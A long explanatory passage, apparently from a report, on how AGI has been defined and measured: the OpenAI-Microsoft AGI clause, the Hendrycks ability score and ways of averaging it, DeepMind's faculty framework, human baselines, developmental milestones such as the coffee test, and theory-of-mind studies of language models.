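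Astra fails the employment test if the test covers all ordinary jobs, because it is software and can't clean a hotel room or rewire a house. It hasn't passed the Marcus and Brundage list of ten tasks either. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus as accepting that Astra seems to be a genuine advance, but knowing of no AI that had passed any of the tasks. This is partly due to a lack of trials, which would require someone to choose the films and novels and find judges. Astra may be close on at least one task. OpenAI says it put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer can check, though this was a single proof and the task calls for *arbitrary* ones.

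Whether Astra meets the charter's definition is an open question. This is awkward for OpenAI, which has a relevant test, GDPval, covering economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches, an opinion newsletter, noticed that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch announcement and the system card, the document that reports a model's test results. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting no result in late October. A high score wouldn't have settled the question, because GDPval uses single tasks and a job can involve months of connected ones.

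The results OpenAI did publish are mixed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The two lower scores make it hard to believe that Astra can reliably take over most office work, although they can't be converted into a share of the economy.

It is also unclear whether Astra has reached the "Competent" row of the DeepMind grid, because placing it there would require comparing it with skilled adults on most kinds of mental work. Whether Astra matches a well-educated adult is unclear as well, since the 57% score is for GPT-5, an older model.

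People who disagree about the definition of AGI can go on disagreeing about any system, however capable it is. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum about a panel on which one speaker said AGI might never happen and another said it already had. So continued disagreement doesn't show that AGI isn't here, though Huxiu argues that it would have stopped if a system had really crossed the threshold.

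### When money depended on the definition

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and for years their agreement contained a clause about AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible. OpenAI alone decided whether AGI had been achieved. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too soon.

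The charter's sentence was too vague for a contract like this. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete condition in 2023. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder says this condition was added to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

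The profit rule is attractive to lawyers because accountants can check profits, but it is a poor marker of intelligence. A mediocre system could meet it by having a billion paying users, while a brilliant one would miss it if its owner gave it away. Even this rule required judgement, because it referred to the *ability* to generate profits rather than to profits already earned.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even for models built after AGI. These terms therefore reduced what the companies could gain or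 lose from the panel's decision. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify the test they would use, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raised the question of how such a group would decide.

The panel arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Quartz (2026) explains that Microsoft therefore no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out what it is owed. Willison concludes that the clause no longer has any effect.

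The companies said they wanted predictability. They had good lawyers, a great deal of money at stake and seven years to find a workable definition of AGI, but they ended up with calendar dates and a cap. Anyone considering putting "AGI" into a contract or a law should probably use dates and a cap instead, or name a specific test result.

The change also makes Brockman's words weaker evidence about Astra. A formal declaration of AGI in 2025 would have gone to a panel and could have cost Microsoft a lot of money. By September 2026 the same claim had no such consequences. Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the new deal and the welcome to "the AGI era", but notes that the order of events doesn't prove a motive.

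### Have the goalposts moved?

Many people who think AGI has arrived accuse the doubters of changing the standard. In Scientific American's article on shifting definitions, a friend of the writer makes this charge, arguing that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or better, if shown them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines master something that seemed uniquely human, we decide it was only mechanical. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), by the consultancy Forrester, makes a similar complaint about the industry and says Astra meets the definition Forrester published 13 months earlier.

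Some of this movement was justified. People once treated chess as a marker of general thinking because the humans who played it well could also do many other things. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could do nothing else, so researchers learned that chess was a bad marker and dropped it without changing their goal. The Turing test has lost standing in much the same way, and GPT-4.5 attracted little attention when it passed in 2025.

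The charge is fairer when the target itself rises. Musser reports that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, although Goertzel and other pioneers expected machines to reach the human level first and pass it later. The prize-level items on the Marcus and Brundage list are an example, since nobody in 1995 thought a person had to make a Nobel-level discovery to count as generally intelligent.

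Definitions of AGI have also become easier to meet. Gubrud's AGI of 1997 had to be able to run a mine, and Minsky's machine had to grease a car, but a system could meet four of the six definitions above without doing any physical work. Siegler recounts that when Brockman was asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". No result could show that a system had failed to reach AGI in that sense. The wording of OpenAI's charter has stayed the same since at least March 2019, so a critic who says that OpenAI hasn't shown that Astra meets the charter's definition is applying OpenAI's own standard.

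ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case. Semafor reported in spring 2026 that the organisation behind it said the test would provide a warning when true AGI arrived. At the time, the best models scored below 1%. When Astra scored far higher in September, the organisation cautioned that this didn't prove AGI. Chollet had said only that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward AGI. His claim still holds, but anyone who took the first announcement literally has reason to feel cheated.

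To avoid this, researchers should publish the definition and the pass mark, and name the judge, before the results come in, as Marcus and Brundage did with their tasks and pass mark. If the definition later turns out to be a bad one, they should give the new version its own name and date and keep reporting results against the old one too. Readers can then see whether the machines improved or the standard changed.

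## Markers of intellectual functioning: profiles of human abilities

Several definitions of AGI require a machine to match people across most kinds of mental work, so checking whether a machine meets them requires a list of those kinds. Psychologists have spent over a century working out such a list for people, and two projects have adapted their research to AI. Both aim to produce an *ability profile*, a set of scores, one for each mental ability, each compared with a human baseline.

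### How psychologists divide intelligence

The list of abilities comes from correlations between test scores. Suppose a thousand people take twenty short tests. People with large vocabularies will tend to know more history, and people who are good at mentally rotating shapes will tend to be good at mentally folding paper. Vocabulary and paper folding will also be correlated, but less strongly. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method that finds a small number of underlying quantities that could produce this pattern, and psychologists interpret those quantities as abilities.

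The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) arranges the results of many studies of human abilities in three levels. General intelligence is at the top. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as working memory, processing speed and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which name goes with which face. According to *A Definition of AGI*, almost all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow CHC, although psychologists still argue about parts of it.

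Factor studies of language models can't detect an ability that every model lacks. CHC has a similar weakness, because an ability that every healthy adult had to the same degree wouldn't show up in the correlations. This matters little when a psychologist tests a person, who almost certainly has the ability, but it matters more when testing a machine, which might lack it.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

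*A Definition of AGI* has 33 authors, led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC, and Gary Marcus. The paper turns CHC's broad abilities into ten headings worth ten points each, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
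| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding rules, adapting when a rule changes |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, most visual tasks |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucinations, some tests of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, some perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music |
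| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't process. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve.

A system earns points by reaching pass marks, which differ by test. For the two science points, it needs the top grade in two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American high-school students take for university credit. Four points for finding rules come from Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the player works out the pattern behind a grid of shapes. Testers give the puzzles once in words and once in pictures. Each time, a system gets nothing if it does worse than the median person, one point if it falls between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points above that. Another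 point requires fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to guess the rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes without warning.

To test long-term memory storage, testers show the system something, give it 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then open a new session. They might ask it to repeat a limerick, retell the plot of a 3,000-word story or match names to cartoon aliens. GPT-5 scored zero on every part of this test, losing ten points. It lost another seven points for speed and four for hallucinations. Together, these make up about half of the 43 points it lost.

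A system can score zero for an ability it partly has. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, it must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests reading clock faces. A system that scores 95% on four of them and 79% on the fifth gets zero, the same as one that can't process images. Schaeffer and colleagues found this problem in strict scoring rules. A developer who uses the AGI score should also keep the results that are compared with each pass mark.

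It's also hard to say how a real graduate would score. The paper gives totals for two models but none for people, and its standards vary from item to item. On some fluency tests a system only has to match a typical well-educated adult, while full marks on Raven's matrices require a score at the 90th percentile. Anyone who has forgotten calculus would lose points. The researchers concede that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is a higher standard than their definition of AGI suggests.

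The website for *A Definition of AGI* lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the paper specifies tasks instead of supplying a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand. The resulting score is useful only if readers trust the grader. Models from 2026 could probably earn some of the points that GPT-5 missed. For example, the paper links the card-sorting item to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did very well. But that item is worth one point, and a model that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would still score 90%.

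The paper bans external tools such as internet search, but leaves unclear whether notes that a product saves about its user between conversations are a tool or part of the system. A 2026 model with such notes might pass several of the memory tests, so two graders could differ by several points depending on how they classify the notes.

### What an average hides

A system with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, but *A Definition of AGI* warns that it would still have a kind of amnesia. The paper recommends reporting the whole profile alongside the total. People who rank systems or draw graphs usually want one number, though, so they have to choose how to combine the ten scores.

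Take a system that scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (9 × 90 + 10) ÷ 10 | 82% |
| Geometric mean | tenth root of 90⁹ × 10 | 72% |
| Harmonic mean | 10 ÷ (9/90 + 1/10) | 50% |
| Lowest score | | 10% |

A system with 82% on every ability would score 82% under all four rules. The rules differ only in how much strong abilities can make up for a weak one. With the arithmetic mean, a ten-point gain raises the score by the same amount whichever ability improves. With the harmonic mean, the one weak ability contributes as much to the sum in the denominator as the nine strong ones together, so improving it raises the score far more than improving a strong one.

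All four belong to one family. If the scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalised mean with exponent *p* is

M(*p*) = [(*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*]^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches negative infinity.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean overstates progress because a general intelligence needs adequate ability everywhere. Fourati considers the lowest score alone too crude, since it changes only when the weakest ability does, and therefore averages M(*p*) over all *p* from −1 to 1. This *coherence measure* is 70% for the system in the example, 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Fourati puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58%, one point above the published total.

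The 24% is fragile because it depends heavily on GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. Any zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of a full score. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, a difference nobody would notice in use, the same formula would give about 36%. Fourati also tries raising the memory storage score to 30% and leaving the others unchanged. The arithmetic mean rises by three points, but the coherence measure more than doubles, to about 55%. A graph of this measure over time would mostly show when developers fixed the worst gap.

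Fourati supports the lower figure, 24%, by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 91.25% on the private version of those puzzles, but this doesn't mean that the winning program had 91% of general intelligence.

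### When strengths should make up for weaknesses

The right rule for combining the scores depends on how a job uses the abilities. If a job needs all ten in turn, as in the toy model of ten components, even the harmonic mean overstates how well a system would do. The example system would finish such a job about 4% of the time.

If two abilities are alternatives, a strong one can replace a weak one. Someone with a poor memory can run an office by keeping good notes. *A Definition of AGI* describes two similar workarounds in AI, which it calls "capability contortions". Developers give models a working memory long enough to hold a whole codebase, to make up for the lack of long-term storage. They also connect models to search engines to make up for unreliable recall. The paper argues that both workarounds have limits. Long working memory takes a lot of computation and isn't enough for jobs that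 depend on weeks of accumulated experience, while a search engine finds facts but doesn't replace memories of past events. A tester should therefore check the workaround on jobs as long as the ones that matter. If it works, the weakness deserves less weight for those jobs.

Some abilities are unrelated to a given job. Fourati also applies the geometric mean inside each of the ten abilities, which lowers GPT-5's auditory score from 60% to about 1%. The drop comes from zeros for speech sounds, rhythm and music, even though GPT-5 had full marks for transcribing speech. Fourati takes the drop as a sign that the original score was inflated. But a court reporter needs to transcribe speech, not keep a beat, so the arithmetic mean is more sensible here.

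The lowest score is useful for judging a claim of human breadth, since one clear gap is enough to reject the claim. The arithmetic mean is probably better for tracking the field from year to year, because it rises with progress in any ability and doesn't depend on how the analyst treats zeros, but it should be reported with the profile. The coherence measure is a useful warning that a profile is uneven, though the profile already shows this.

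### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues' framework, published in March 2026, also has ten headings, but draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. *Metacognition* is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer is a guess. *Executive functions* are the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, including planning, resisting impulses and switching to a new approach. The last two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

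The choice of headings makes a large difference. Planning is worth one point out of 100 in the Hendrycks score, but it is a main part of one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties. Mathematics is worth ten points in the Hendrycks score but is not a separate faculty. Speed is also worth ten points, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it across all the faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

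Their procedure has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, isolate the faculty, and vary in format and difficulty, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This gives a percentile for each faculty and avoids averaging across faculties, though the testers still have to combine the tasks within each one.

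Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles, based on how a system compares with a sample of people on ten faculties. A system below the median on any faculty will probably struggle with some real situations. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

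Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is a reasonable guess for mental abilities, one in eleven would. So a machine that passed would be more evenly capable than most of the people in the sample.

The paper's profiles illustrate hypothetical systems. Profiling real systems requires tests that didn't exist in March 2026, when Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in benchmark coverage.

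### What the competition produced

To fill those gaps, DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle ran a competition to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced that entries would be open for a month from 17 March 2026, with $200,000 in prizes. Half the money would go to the top two entries in each of the five categories, and half to four grand-prize winners. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by one entrant, explains that the competition was held because existing tests mix recall with reasoning, so a high score may come from either.

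One winner in the executive functions category was Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two designers, describes the farm games, in which the player chooses each turn between gathering resources and building a farm that will produce them later. Partway through, the target changes, and the player may need a new plan. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

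The battle games are a simplified version of Pokémon in which the player must work out which creatures beat which. Another model, Qwen3-30B, found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing the others to confirm they were worse. It committed to the good match around turn 13, just as the game reversed the rules, and then didn't look for a new one. These failures are far more useful to a developer than a low average score, because they show a model that recognises a mistake but doesn't act on it, or learns something but doesn't use it.

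The same designer first considered a test of metacognition based on betting. A model's stated confidence may have no effect on what it does, so the test infers confidence from the model's decisions to bet. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3, and declining to answer costs nothing. A model that maximises its expected winnings will answer only when it is more than 75% sure, so each decision shows whether its real confidence is above that threshold. The method assumes that the model bets to maximise its winnings.

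Turn Bench is still far from what the framework calls for. Five people tried the battle games and found them easy, which shows that people can do them but isn't enough to calculate a percentile. The designer also can't be sure that the models performed as well as they could, since wording affects their performance. The designer acknowledges that Turn Bench doesn't resemble real work and hasn't been shown to give stable results when the wording changes.

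The judging also drew criticism. nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that people in the Kaggle community dismissed one grand-prize entry as AI-generated slop. This is weak evidence against the entry, and a test written with an AI's help could still be good. But the complaint suggests why the framework calls for an independent audit of the tasks.

DeepMind's next public test, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 prompts. Kelly (2026) announced it in November in *Humanity's First Exam*. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that it checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, instead of just once. A percentile based on average scores can hide occasional failures on such questions. A system could be at the 90th percentile for reasoning and still get one easy question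 in fifty wrong in a way that no adult would.

### How to build a sound human baseline

Both projects depend on knowing how people do, and good human data are rarer than good model data. Burnell and colleagues set out most of what a sound baseline needs:

1. Choose the population and sample it properly. Colleagues and online volunteers are easier to recruit than the representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education that they propose, but are probably better at puzzles than most people.
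2. Give people and systems the same tasks, with the same instructions, worked examples and format for answers. Time limits and the number of attempts should match too, or the report should state the difference.
3. Give them the same tools. If the system can search the internet, the people should be able to as well. For some faculties neither should, because a history quiz with internet access no longer tests memory.
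4. Run the system several times.
5. Report the uncertainty, including doubts about whether the tasks measure the right faculty.

Estimates of a system's percentile are very uncertain when the human sample is small. If a system beats four people out of five, the best estimate puts it at the 80th percentile, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. If it beats 800 out of 1,000, the interval is about 77% to 82%. The top of the range is especially hard to measure. When nobody in a sample of 100 does better than the system, as many as 3% of the population still might, which is millions of people in a large country. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate.

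Some purposes don't need a baseline like this. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and that the study established that untrained people can solve all of them. That is enough to show that a model's failures aren't due to impossible puzzles, but not to tell what share of adults the model outperforms. A "human baseline" on a graph can refer to either kind of comparison, so it helps to check which one was used.

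### Do human abilities carry over to machines?

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics, up to multivariable calculus, but can't remember a phone number from two days ago. In a person, that combination would suggest a brain injury. Psychologists can often infer a person's other abilities from a few short tests, but GPT-5's profile suggests that testers can't do the same with a machine.

*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts how well people do on other mental tasks, but doesn't necessarily do so for AI. It therefore gives this reasoning the same weight as every other ability and treats Raven's matrices as a test of finding rules, not of general intelligence. The ten headings then serve as a checklist, which doesn't require the correlations found in people to hold for machines.

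That reply answers only part of the objection, because the divisions between the headings also come from studies of people. Storing memories and retrieving them are separate abilities in CHC. If they were combined, leaving nine equally weighted abilities, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57% without any change to the model. The difference is small, but other divisions could produce bigger ones, and there is no machine-based reason to prefer any of them.

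More fundamentally, the same task may test different things in people and machines. Repeating "Dog, 7, Apple, 3, Chair" tests a person's working memory, but a language model still has the list in its text, so the task is closer to copying. Counting the letters in a word is easy for anyone who can read, but GPT-4 had trouble with such tasks because language models receive tokens, not letters. Burnell and colleagues treat the direct perception of text as an ability that humans don't have, and propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it on a page. Comparing what people and machines can accomplish, even when they do it differently, is a good general rule.

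They also expect that some human abilities won't matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities outside the ten headings, which a percentile profile can't measure. The profile also can't show how far a system exceeds people, because a system that barely beats everyone in the sample gets the same score as one that solves problems no human could. A government worried about dangerous capabilities would learn little from such a profile.

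The objection is weakest when the goal is to match the breadth of human abilities. A list of those abilities is then the right checklist, since a system that lacks one of them doesn't match human generality, whatever the correlations are. The objection is strongest when someone uses a profile to predict how a system will do at work. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* notes that decades of evidence connect people's results on mental tests with professional success, but almost nothing comparable exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still need to collect this evidence. They expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will do badly in complicated dealings with people. Researchers could test both predictions by measuring the profiles of a few dozen systems, giving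 them real jobs, and checking whether the weak faculties predict which jobs go wrong. Until someone does this, a low score on a faculty is a good reason to investigate a system further, but a high score is weak grounds for trusting it with a job.

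## Markers of development and social functioning

An ability profile records how well a system does on separate mental tests. Psychologists also compare a child's abilities with those of other children, and assess how well a person handles everyday life, including dealing with other people. Both approaches could supply markers for AI, and a group of AGI researchers based an early plan for tracking progress on the first.

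### A map based on child development

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) proposes milestones toward AGI but no fixed route between them. The plan came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Adams, Arel and colleagues agreed on the goal, a system that can match people across the full range of mental abilities. Agreeing on a starting point was harder because each approach to AGI began somewhere different. They chose to follow human development from birth to adulthood.

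The vertical axis shows what an individual can do alone, using the four stages of the psychologist Jean Piaget:

- Up to about two, in the *sensorimotor* stage, infants learn to perceive and move, and to search for hidden objects.
- From two to six, in the *preoperational* stage, they gain language, drawing and mental images, but can't yet coordinate these logically.
- From six to adolescence, in the *concrete operational* stage, they learn to reason about numbers and categories.
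- From adolescence, in the *formal operational* stage, they can reason deductively and about hypothetical events.

The horizontal axis shows engagement with other people and their culture, and draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Its first point is internalisation, in which children who once thought out loud learn to think silently. The second is the zone of proximal development, the things a child can do with help but not yet alone. The third is the tools a culture hands down, such as books and calculators. This axis is the weaker of the two, because Vygotsky's ideas describe how society shapes thinking, and a child doesn't finish with one before starting the next, so it's unclear what a system has gained by moving to the right.

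Adams and colleagues placed six scenarios on the map, with Nilsson's employment test as a seventh at the far corner.

| Scenario | What the system has to do | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool | Play, build and talk with people, as a robot or in a virtual world | Children under six |
| Reading | Work through a school reading course, starting with picture books | Younger schoolchildren |
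| Stories and scenes | Turn a story into a film, or put a film into words | Children and adults |
| Video games | Learn unfamiliar games from the screen, sound and score | Children and adults |
| High school | Join a real class as an avatar and keep up with it | Teenagers |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Most ten-year-olds, after some practice |
| Employment test | Do the jobs people do for pay | Adults |

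The ages in the last column give a rough position on Piaget's axis. Preschool belongs to the second stage, the reading course mostly to the third, and high school to the fourth. Games and stories cover large areas of the map because they range from very simple to very demanding.

Each scenario consists of tasks. In one preschool task, the system learns to build a block structure, such as a pyramid, through imitation, rewards and spoken instruction. It succeeds if it learns faster with the spoken instruction than without it. The task therefore measures how much the system gains from a teacher, which is what interested Vygotsky.

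Another preschool task is a version of the *false-belief task*, which psychologists have used with children since the 1980s. While Sam is in the room, Ben puts a red ball in a red box. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the tester asks the system where Sam thinks the ball is. The correct answer is the red box. To get it, the system has to distinguish what Sam believes from what is true. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states *theory of mind*.

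### The coffee test in full

The coffee test began with an interview in which Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever be able to make coffee in someone's home. Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a test with rules. The robot starts at the front door of a home whose owner has agreed to take part but has no special knowledge of robots. It has to knock or ring, explain why it is there, and wait to be invited in. It then has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the owner's taste, and serve it in another room. It can ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

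About half of this is social. The robot should understand someone who points to a cupboard and says the coffee is there, and it should react sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door or the owner doesn't want it inside. Adams and colleagues thought the test would be very hard to cheat on. A developer could store the design of every coffee maker ever sold, but couldn't program the movements for every kitchen in advance, so the easiest way to pass would be to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. A robot that makes coffee in its developer's kitchen hasn't passed, because the main difficulty is working in an unfamiliar house.

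### The 25, 50 and 90% rule

The workshop also listed 14 areas of competence, including perception, memory, movement, reasoning, learning, communication, emotion and social interaction. As a rule of thumb, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that developers can reasonably claim interesting progress toward AGI if their system does well on tasks from 25% of the areas (four, rounding up) in several of the scenarios. At 50% (seven areas) they can claim very substantial progress, and at 90% (13 areas) they are almost there.

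The rule is easy to apply and rewards breadth, but it doesn't define what counts as doing well in an area. It also weights every area equally, so a system that lacked only the ability to learn would be "almost there". Goertzel co-wrote both this rule and the 2011 argument that a system with most of its critical parts might hardly work at all. If that argument is right, the last area could take longer than the other thirteen. Adams and colleagues wrote that the rule was not a rigorous measure of progress, only better than having no roadmap.

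They also saw that a developer could write a separate program for each task and bundle the programs. Their partial answer was that many of the areas involve learning, so even a bundle would need programs that can learn a good deal.

The requirement to succeed in several scenarios greatly affects how current models score. A language model would probably pass seven areas if the testers accepted written versions of the tasks, because it can reason, calculate, plan and converse. In a robot preschool or at a stranger's front door, the same model would score almost nothing because it has no body. Anyone who quotes a percentage under this rule should therefore name the scenarios as well as the areas.

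### Why the map has no route

Adams and colleagues refused to say which abilities should come first, although both of their axes came from theories of how children develop. Researchers in developmental robotics or deep learning often assumed that seeing and moving had to precede language, while those who built systems on logic found it more natural to start with language and inference. A fixed order would have favoured one camp, and the workshop's participants wanted all of them to cooperate. They didn't propose a competition for the same reason, since its organisers would have had to decide what to reward first.

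The refusal looks wise now. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI on the ten-ability score, but its strengths are not the abilities a child develops first. The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 show that language models could do work from Piaget's last stage before they had most of the skills from his first. Reaching a high milestone is therefore weak evidence that a machine has reached the lower ones, so the map works better as a checklist with a result for every scenario.

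### How clinicians judge everyday functioning

Clinicians diagnose intellectual disability when a person has significant limitations in both intellectual functioning and *adaptive functioning*, which is how well a person handles the demands of daily life, and those limitations began during childhood or adolescence. People with the diagnosis typically have an IQ of about 70 or below, but someone with that score who holds down a job, pays the rent and keeps up friendships may not meet the criteria. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has graded severity by adaptive functioning instead of IQ since 2013, because adaptive functioning determines how much support a person needs.

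Adaptive functioning covers three kinds of skill. Conceptual skills include reading and handling money and time. Social skills include getting on with people, following rules and noticing when someone is taking advantage. Practical skills include washing, cooking, travelling, working and staying safe.

The Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales are a common way to measure everyday skills. An interviewer asks a parent or carer about hundreds of ordinary activities, and scores each by whether the person usually, sometimes or never does it without help. The interviewer then uses a table to convert the total to a score relative to people of the same age, whose average is 100. The score is based on what the person normally does, so a teenager who can cross a road safely when a psychologist is watching, but usually doesn't look, gets a low mark for crossing roads.

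Most AI tests instead measure how well a system can do under good conditions. Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system's abilities from its *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do. They think researchers need good tools for measuring both, but their ten faculties cover only abilities.

A version of the Vineland for AI might look like this.

| Skills | Question about a person | Question about an AI system |
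|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Does she keep track of her money? | Are its accounts still right after three months? |
| Social | Does she notice when someone is tricking her? | Does it turn down a customer with an invented reason for a discount? |
| Practical | Does she get help when something goes wrong at home? | Does it stop and ask when an order fails, instead of guessing? |

The people who work with the system would answer the questions after weeks of ordinary use, and would count how often they had to step in. Adults doing the same job would provide the human baseline. The amount of support a system needs would itself be a useful marker, since it would fall gradually as systems improved and an employer could understand it without a theory of intelligence.

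Nobody seems to have built such a scale, probably partly because it would be slow and developers replace their models every few months. Humanity's First Exam is also meant to show what a system *usually* does, using simple questions that a model must get right every time, but these are separate prompts, not parts of a working life. For now the evidence consists of separate studies of social skill and a few trials of practical work.

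### False beliefs and transparent bags

Language models did well on false-belief tasks surprisingly early. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) recounts how Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, found that a GPT-3.5 model solved 93% of them, about as many as a nine-year-old. Kosinski later made the test much stricter. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model got credit only if it answered all eight correctly. On this stricter test, GPT-3.5 solved about a fifth of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved three quarters, roughly as many as six-year-olds do.

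The true-belief versions matter because a model can pass the standard task by learning that the answer is always the place where the object used to be. Another reason, given in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a model that gets a true-belief story wrong probably can't follow the story, so its failure on a false-belief story isn't specific evidence that it can't reason about minds.

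In 2023, Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, showed that small changes to the task could make GPT-3.5 fail. In a well-known version, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. Newer models may well get this right, but they may have been trained on Ullman's examples, which have been public for over three years.

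Later tests cover more than simple false beliefs about boxes and bags. *CogToM* (2026) includes stories in which one character is wrong about what another believes, misunderstandings that arise from a false belief, and seven tasks on non-literal language. GPT-4 did better than people on some tests of irony. Models, like children, have tended to do worse when a question is about what one person thinks another believes.

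Researchers distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting what someone will think or do, from *functional* theory of mind, which is acting sensibly on that prediction. The *Survey* also reports that models strong in the literal kind don't necessarily have the functional kind, and this finding matters more for judging social ability. A false-belief task measures only the literal kind, because the system never has to interact with Sam.

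### Cooperation and bargaining

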